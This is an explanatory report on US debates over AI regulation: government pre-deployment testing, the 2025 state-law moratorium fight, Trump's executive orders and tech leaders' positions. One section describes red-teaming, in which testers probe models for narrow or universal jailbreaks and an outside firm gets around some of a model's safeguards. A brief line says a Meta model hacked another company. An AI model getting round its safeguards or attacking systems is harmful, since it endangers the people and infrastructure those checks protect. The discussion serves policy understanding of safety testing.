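# US political coalitions on AI regulation: technology executives, populists and national-security hawks

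## What would government testing of an AI model involve?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones. No federal statute requires these companies to show a model to the government before releasing it, and since 2025 Americans have argued about whether a law should.

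The dispute crosses party lines. Many investors and some technology executives oppose any government role in releases. Populists, here meaning politicians and activists of the left or right who present AI as something a corporate elite imposes on ordinary people, want compulsory tests or something stronger. National-security hawks, who judge AI policy first by its effect on American security and the rivalry with China, want early access to the models without slowing the companies down. Most of the argument is about pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and about what should happen after a bad result.

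### Who does the testing now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. In an opinion piece written the next day, Carvao (2025) interpreted it as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By October 2026 the unit had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to include "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

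OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined them in May 2026. In late June these five were the only companies with agreements, and Meta was the only major American developer without one. Officials had been pressing Meta by email to sign, four unnamed people told the New York Times, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Meta told Reuters that it hoped to sign soon.

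CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Specialists from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but CAISI's own job is to lead the unclassified work. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, is the main body for classified work. Under an executive order of June 2026, it decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to call for special handling.

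CAISI has limited resources for this testing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. At that point it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings on certain AI systems, which led members of Congress to ask why. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, has pointed out that developers released six models in a recent three-month span. A unit of this size might struggle to keep up if it had to examine every one at length.

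Control over the unit is also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, citing a report in The Information that relied on an unnamed White House official. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the unit more money and standing. Outsiders cannot easily check either prediction while the findings stay private.

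### What the testers do

CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", in the words of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It tests whether a model can break into computer systems or would give useful help to somebody trying to make a weapon. For hacking, a tester might give the model the code of a real program, ask it to find flaws, and then check whether an attack built on one of those flaws works.

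Testers need to measure the model's ability separately from its safeguards. A publicly available model normally refuses dangerous requests because its developer has trained it to refuse and added filters. Testers therefore learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards, so developers often give CAISI a version with them reduced or removed.

Another kind of test uses the version that the public will get. Testers look for a "jailbreak", a way of wording or structuring requests that gets around the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for a few kinds of request, while a universal one opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. Before launching its Fable 5 model in 2026, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found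 a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic also conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, and that no developer can currently protect a model against every jailbreak.

So a test seldom ends with a clear pass, and somebody has to decide how much danger is too much. After Fable's release, for example, an outside company, reportedly Amazon, showed that it could get around some of the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a handful of minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. More testing might have narrowed the factual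 dispute, but the two sides had not agreed on how much danger was acceptable, so even a clear result would have left room for disagreement about what to do.

### Five options, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a developer has finished training a model that can find unknown flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power companies use. This ability is as valuable to attackers who find the flaws first as it is to defenders, who can repair them. The developer's obligations at this point depend on which of five policies the country has chosen.

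Under company self-policing, a developer must do only what its own safety policy requires. It may test the model, hire an auditor, or release the model in stages. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos model to a select group of users before offering the public Fable, which has the same underlying abilities but more filters. Only the developer can stop a release. The voluntary accord that six companies reached with the White House in September 2026 is mainly self-policing because it relies on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework.

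Under voluntary government access, the developer gives CAISI the model to test before release and learns the results. The government may also help choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. With the flaw-finding model, a hospital network might finish its repairs before any criminal could use the model. The developer can still decline to take part, and it can release the model even after a bad result.

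Voluntary testing still has drawbacks. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, favour a voluntary scheme but acknowledge that developers who take part release their models later than rivals who do not. They also acknowledge that officials who help select trusted partners can favour some companies over others, and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. Secrecy makes the current scheme harder to judge. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August 2026 without disclosing the document or the testing metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It still had not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

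A mandatory testing and reporting law would define a class of models, require developers to submit them for examination, and penalise those who refused. A lighter version would require developers only to report the results of their own tests. Mandatory testing need not include a government veto, though people often assume it does. Unless the law also gave an agency the power to block a release, the developer of the flaw-finding model could submit it, receive an alarming result, and still release it immediately.

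Such a duty would still be of some use. The government would learn of the danger in time to protect its own systems and warn others, and a company that went ahead after a bad result would struggle to claim in court that it hadn't known of the danger.

Government approval, also called licensing or preclearance, requires a developer to apply for permission and wait until an agency grants it before releasing a model. The agency can stop the release by refusing permission or delaying its decision. Cars and medicines show how this differs from mandatory testing. American carmakers must meet federal safety standards, but they certify their own vehicles and can sell them without asking first. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

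Some proposals fall between mandatory testing and approval by giving the government the power to block a model. The company can release the model unless officials act, whereas an approval requirement would make it wait for their permission, which could delay the launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 for a power to "block or deter deployment" of models that third-party assessments find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

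A pause or ban forbids a whole class of AI systems, for a fixed time or until some condition is met, and it may cover training as well as release. If the flaw-finding model fell in that class, its developer could not release it however well it had done in tests, and might never have been allowed to build it. Whoever wrote the ban and whoever can lift it would make the decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, took this position in October 2025, when it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

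### What a president can order, and what needs Congress

An executive order is a formal instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to direct the NSA to build a benchmark, or to direct officials to offer companies an agreement, but an order alone cannot place a new legal duty on a private company. That requires a new statute or an existing one that gives the president the necessary power. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, ruling that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

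An executive order is therefore better suited to self-policing and voluntary access than to a general system of approval. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump specified that the model-testing section should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Orders are also fragile, because Congress controls the money agencies need to carry them out and the next president can cancel them with a signature.

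Biden's order of 30 October 2023 made reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. It applied to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. They had to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They did not need permission to release a model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the presidential basis for those duties. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place after the revocation.

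Older statutes sometimes let a president do much more than require reporting. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everybody within hours.

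Commerce did this with an "is informed" letter, which export-control law lets it use to tell one company privately that a particular transaction now requires a licence, without public rule-making or a vote in Congress. Just Security explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but according to Rozenshtein it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. For the moment, the letter stopped a product that was already on sale, even though the government had no licensing system for AI models.

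It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Export controls on technology apply when someone "releases" the technology to a foreigner, and a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under Commerce's own earlier rules, merely potential access is not a release and cloud computing is a service outside the controls. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own systems on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat handing over the finished program as a release.

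Two other details suggest the same. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted foreigners from everywhere. In January 2026, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law plainly covered it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after a lawsuit challenged them. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models for review before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The promise is legally voluntary, but it is harder to see it as freely made because the government had just forced the company's main products off the market.

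The episode makes the five options harder to rank, because even under a voluntary system an administration may find an older power to halt a release. But an export letter cannot provide a regular procedure with a published threshold, a deadline for the decision and a route of appeal. Rozenshtein argues that only Congress can create a proper framework of that kind. Anthropic objected to the letter but said that it also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

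### Main events since January 2025

- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI.
- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick announces that the AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **Early 2026:** The Defense Department labels Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models.
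- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **May 2026:** Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures aligned with Trump's movement urge him to require testing of advanced models.
- **21 May 2026:** Trump calls off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the ceremony, as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* recounts.
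- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs a revised order with a voluntary testing framework.
- **12 June 2026:** Commerce orders Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **30 June 2026:** Commerce lifts those controls.
- **3 August 2026:** The White House says that it has finalised the testing framework, but does not publish it.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord with the White House.
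- **October 2026:** Trump names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar.
- **3 November 2026:** Voters elect a new Congress in the midterm elections.
- **8 November 2026:** The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the six companies carry out the accord, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News.

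## How did the fight over state AI laws divide Republicans?

Republicans first split openly over AI in 2025, when they disagreed about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress had passed no general AI statute, so states had begun to write their own. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, a summary of the dispute by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that leading technology companies wanted a pause on state AI laws while the federal government worked out a national framework. Republican committee leaders in Congress tried to enact a pause, but Republican governors, attorneys general and a few members of Congress stopped it.

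### The moratorium of 2025

The proposal began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which released its part of Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a large budget package, in May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025) dates the text to 11 May. Section 43201 would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems, including laws already in force. Laws that apply to everybody, such as privacy laws and bans on deceptive business practices, would apparently have remained enforceable. The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it.

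Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. Under his version, a state that regulated AI would have lost only its access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to the Insurance Journal (2025).

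Some Republican senators feared for the much larger broadband grants that their states already expected, Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported. The last version of the moratorium, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), gave them some reason to worry. If a state took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law that the moratorium forbade, the Commerce Department could have taken back "grant funds", which the clause did not limit to the new money.

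That last version was a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had objected to the original. It cut the ban to five years. It also exempted general laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but only where they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Any company facing a child-safety law could have argued that the law's burden was undue, leaving a court to decide.

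Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Section 230 is the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn came to a similar view within about a day, and on the night of 30 June she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

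Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" in a conversation the night before. Cruz blamed its collapse on outside interests, naming China, Gavin Newsom and other Democratic politicians, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. He did not mention the Republican governors who had written to Congress opposing the moratorium.

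Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment without a recorded vote, since many colleagues would rather not vote on it. Blackburn asked for a roll call anyway. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

The margin is a poor measure of Republican opinion because the moratorium was already lost by the time of the vote, and senators who liked it gained nothing by defending it. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it, and The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes the rebellion as small. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, a five-year version might well have become law. Trump signed the budget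 bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

### Why some Republicans turned against it

Blackburn mainly argued that states were already protecting children and performers while Congress had failed to act. Performers matter in Tennessee, the home of the country music industry. She told the Senate that Congress had passed neither an online privacy law nor the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she warned that the compromise could let "Big Tech" keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

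Many conservatives have long believed that the large technology platforms censor them, and they saw no reason to free the same companies from state law. This distrust later led Steve Bannon and other Trump allies to ask for mandatory testing. Blackburn did not oppose preemption in principle. She said that states must stay free to act until Congress passed its own protections, which left room for a bargain.

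Other dissenters cared more about who should make the rules. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, voted for the House bill and later admitted she had not known it contained the moratorium. She celebrated the Senate vote with the words "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now". Some Republicans also argued that the ban would endanger jobs and let realistic fake videos spread.

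State Republican officials had the most direct interest, because the moratorium would have taken power from them. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led a letter against it from a majority of the Republican governors, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. She presented the provision's removal as a victory for both Trump's bill and the governors, which let her oppose the provision without opposing the president. More than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties, who called the provision "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms associated with AI". Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators.

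### Fifty sets of rules, or none

Supporters of preemption object first to the cost of complying with state AI laws. A company that offers a chatbot online offers it in every state at once, so it may have to follow fifty sets of definitions, disclosures and reporting duties. Start-ups, unlike large firms, often cannot afford the lawyers this requires. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. Supporters add that one big state can in effect regulate the whole country, because developers will not build a separate model for California. Cruz and Trump also argue that state rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

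These figures probably overstate the conflict between states' laws. Legislatures reject most bills, and many of the laws that pass concern narrow abuses. The attorneys general's own examples include sexual deepfakes, deception of voters, spam calls and software that landlords use to set rents. A start-up can obey fifty bans on sexual deepfakes at little more cost than one, but the complaint about conflicting laws would have more force if fifty states each set different rules for auditing hiring software.

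The start-up argument is even weaker for frontier models. California has gone furthest, and its rule on catastrophic risk, in effect since the start of 2026, requires major developers such as OpenAI to explain how they plan to reduce such risks, according to the Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). No federal statute imposes a similar duty, so a moratorium with nothing in its place would have removed binding rules on the most capable models and left only the companies' own promises.

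Opponents of preemption also say that states can respond faster when a new harm appears. Supporters reply that this speed produces badly drafted laws. They can point to Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, which industry heavily criticized and the legislature replaced before its main duties took effect. The two sides might agree on a federal law that set strong duties and overrode state laws, but they disagree about whether Congress must write the federal standard before it blocks the states. Industry has little reason to accept a demanding standard once state laws are blocked, but each new state law passed while Congress waits gives the lawmakers who wrote it a reason to resist any federal deal.

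### The defence bill and the December order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly asked for preemption. On 25 November attorneys general from 36 states and territories urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* lists Republican signatories from Idaho, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. Texas and Florida, the two largest states with Republican attorneys general, are not on the list. Congressional negotiators left the moratorium out of the compromise bill they released in early December.

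Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in five ways:

- The attorney general was to create, within 30 days, a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
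- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list were to lose some of their remaining broadband money, and agencies were to consider withholding other grants from states that would not promise to leave such laws unenforced.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) were to look for ways to override state law with their existing powers.
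- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The order also shows that the White House had listened to the July rebels. Trump wrote that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship and respect copyright, which is close to Blackburn's list of kids, conservatives and creators. He told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or rules on states' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft bill and do not limit the litigation task force.

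### What came of the order

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026). In the two best-known disputes since then, the Justice Department has backed lawsuits that Elon Musk's xAI had already brought. One challenged Colorado's discrimination law, and the other challenges Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The department filed a statement of interest in the Minnesota case in August 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Supporting xAI in that case was awkward for an administration that had promised to spare child-safety laws, since sexual deepfakes were among the harms that had turned Republicans against the moratorium.

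By November the task force no longer existed as a separate unit. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Nextgov, reports that Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, had ordered it merged into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October. The new group also directs prosecutions of people who use AI for fraud and other crimes. The department has not disclosed the group's staff or budget, so it is hard to know whether lawsuits against states will now get more or less attention.

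The FTC was supposed to issue its policy statement by 11 March 2026, but in July it was still collecting comments on a draft. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* explains the draft's reasoning. If a state forbids AI systems to produce results that differ between racial groups, a developer might adjust accurate outputs to avoid liability while still advertising its system as accurate. That would deceive customers, which federal law forbids. Since a state cannot require a company to break federal law, the FTC considers such a state law "impliedly preempted", meaning that it gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

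The argument is weak because it assumes that the state law forces developers to deceive customers, when they could comply with both laws by disclosing the adjustment. The draft's main example was also out of date, because Colorado had already repealed the provision that the FTC criticised. Its replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers AI used in "consequential decisions" about consumers. The FTC did not answer when a reporter for Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) asked which current state or city laws broke federal law. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that the real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026), from the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that preemption of this kind has to come from Congress.

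The funding threats are harder to assess. Like Cruz's Senate text, they offer states money in return for not enforcing their AI laws, but a president has much less freedom than Congress to attach conditions to grants. Trump's order reflects this limit by withholding broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and it applies only to what is left after states have paid to build their networks. The threats can work without any state losing money if they lead legislators to drop a bill, but few legislators would give that as their reason. The threats may have contributed to Colorado's retreat, but the state was also facing xAI's lawsuit and complaints from local businesses, and it had begun to reconsider its law well before the order.

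The FCC's deadline runs from the date Commerce publishes its list of onerous state laws. Congress had not enacted a preemption law by early December 2026, although a bipartisan House draft in June proposed combining federal duties for large developers with a three-year ban on state laws aimed at model development.

State officials kept up their pressure. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). On 14 October eight attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They sued under general laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices,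 which even the 2025 moratorium would largely have left in force.

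## Which technology leaders oppose federal oversight, and why?

The technology companies that asked Congress to block state AI laws said they wanted a national framework instead. Some of the industry's most influential people do not want that framework to include a federal examiner for new models. But few of them reject every government role, and three have described roles they would accept.

### Who the opponents are

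David Sacks, a venture capitalist, telephoned Trump in May 2026 to argue against an order on AI testing. By then he held only an advisory position. He co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which cannot make rules. He had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until 26 March, when he said in a television interview that his time in the post was over, Reuters reported. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had been a special government employee, a status that limits a person to 130 days of service.

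Sacks has money in the industry through his firm, Craft Ventures. The White House waived ethics restrictions so he could keep his investments while in office, according to a 2025 letter to him from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and political opponent. She wrote that he was "deeply invested" in companies his post allowed him to affect.

In August 2026 Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He added that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes these remarks as part of a longer quarrel with Anthropic, which Sacks accuses of seeking rules that only it could easily follow. By September he had told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*,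 that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Other venture investors share much of this view. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2023 that "'Regulation' of AI (math) is the foundation of a new totalitarianism" (Fortune, 2024). His firm had invested in scores of AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI (Fortune, 2024), so it has a stake in some of the largest developers as well as in the start-ups that investors usually say they are protecting. Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, has warned that excessive restrictions would drive investment out of the United States.

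Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, runs a venture firm that backs AI start-ups. On 9 September 2026 he debated Joe Allen, a populist critic of AI, before a conservative audience in Dallas. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) presents the event as a defeat for the technology's defenders. Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz have helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections).

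Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips American companies use to train frontier models. If developers slowed down, Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips. On 14 September 2026, Trump called Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and told the audience that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". Experts cited in The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) believe Huang has more influence with Trump than the other executives who have courted the president.

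Huang called the choice between rapid progress and safety false at the same event, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). He also said that numerical estimates of the chance of human extinction had too little science behind them, and recalled failed predictions that AI would soon replace radiologists. He argued that if a laboratory loses control of a system, its engineers should find the cause, fix it and improve their monitoring. *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못* (황, 2026), a Korean account of the event, gives this reasoning at length.

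On 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone* that any policy that slowed American releases, even by a month, "could add significant risk to American leadership". Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Meta pays for its models largely with advertising, which brings in $59.36 billion a quarter. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". In March Trump named Zuckerberg to the advisory council that Sacks co-chairs.

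Trump also called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August about a plan for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg clearly opposed the plan. Another person familiar with the call said that he stopped short of asking Trump to drop it, and mainly wanted the body's leaders to share the administration's relaxed approach. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) cites Politico for both accounts, which are anonymous.

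Elon Musk's position is the hardest to classify. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2024 he supported a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. In the first months of Trump's second term, he ran the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff and programmes. Unnamed sources told Semafor that in May 2026 he joined Zuckerberg and Sacks in persuading the White House to call off the testing order.

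Yank-Jacobs (2026) observed in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that by September Musk had joined the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in calling for slower development, while Zuckerberg had not. Musk's company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. It signed a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI the same month he reportedly lobbied against the order, and it has sued two states over their AI laws. Musk may fear the technology and still object to particular rules, or to rules that rivals helped design.

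### What they would accept

Taken literally, Andreessen was condemning any regulation of AI, but he wrote that sentence before models could find and exploit serious flaws in software. The other leaders have been more open to regulation.

Sacks opposes a testing agency and an approval process, but he has said the country should have some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors have no ties to the AI companies. 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview, also reports that he agreed with Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, that developers should answer in court for unsafe products. He argues that product liability law already gives companies a reason to be careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes his complaint that the AI labs wanted relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

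Liability has weaknesses as a substitute for testing. Courts act after the damage, and an attack on hospitals or power companies could cost more than the developer can pay. American courts have also not settled when software counts as a "product". From 9 December 2026, European law will treat standalone software as a product and apply strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Sacks's alternative might need similar legislation to work well in the United States.

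Huang told a meeting on AI held by King Charles in September that lawmakers should regulate products, not AI itself, according to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under this approach, an agency might examine a self-driving car or a diagnostic tool, but not the model inside it. That would suit many ordinary uses of AI, but it would work poorly for a general model that can break into computer systems, because the danger comes from the model itself and no existing product regulator is responsible for it.

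Zuckerberg objects to the delay that federal oversight could cause. He proposes that developers give the government "checkpoints", copies of a model saved partway through training, and provide engineers to help repair weaknesses in important systems. Officials would see new models earlier than they do now, but he rejects a "rigid process and review timeline" and does not propose letting officials hold back a release. Inside Meta, he is giving the independent directors power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each model meets them.

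OpenAI supported the May order, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed the revised version, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met members of both parties to oppose proposals for compulsory government approval, CBS News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers* (2026). Altman therefore opposes federal oversight only where it requires government approval.

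The May order set up a voluntary process and expressly ruled out licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that the people who fought it objected to "the government having any settled role at all". That is probably too strong for Sacks and Zuckerberg, given what they said later, but they do seem to oppose any standing procedure for officials to examine models before public release, even a voluntary one.

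### Would a delay hand China the lead?

The argument that opponents make most often, and the one that Trump repeats, depends on four premises:

- The American lead is short. Sacks put it at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.
- Government review would delay American releases by a significant part of that lead.
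- China would not slow its own developers in the same way.
- A country that loses the lead will struggle to regain it. Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that "once you do, it's hard to catch up", because developers and customers settle on the leader's technology and are then reluctant to leave it.

The first premise rests on Sacks's own estimate, but the estimate is plausible, and even the opponents' critics rarely claim that the lead is long. If it is correct, the 90-day review in the draft of the May order would have used up a third to a half of the lead, and Zuckerberg's single month would use up a ninth to a sixth.

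That sum exaggerates the loss, because review delays a model's release but not the developer's research. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so a three-month review would put American products three months behind where they would have been, and the gap would not grow with each new model. The company could use the finished model in its own research during the review, and foreign laboratories would have to wait longer to copy it by training on its answers. The developer would still lose revenue and get less feedback from users, and customers might choose another product during those three months.

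China is also less permissive than the third premise suggests. Kahn notes that its rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the state before launch, mainly to control political content. Chinese developers therefore already need a kind of preclearance, though it targets different dangers and may take less time than a thorough test for hacking ability.

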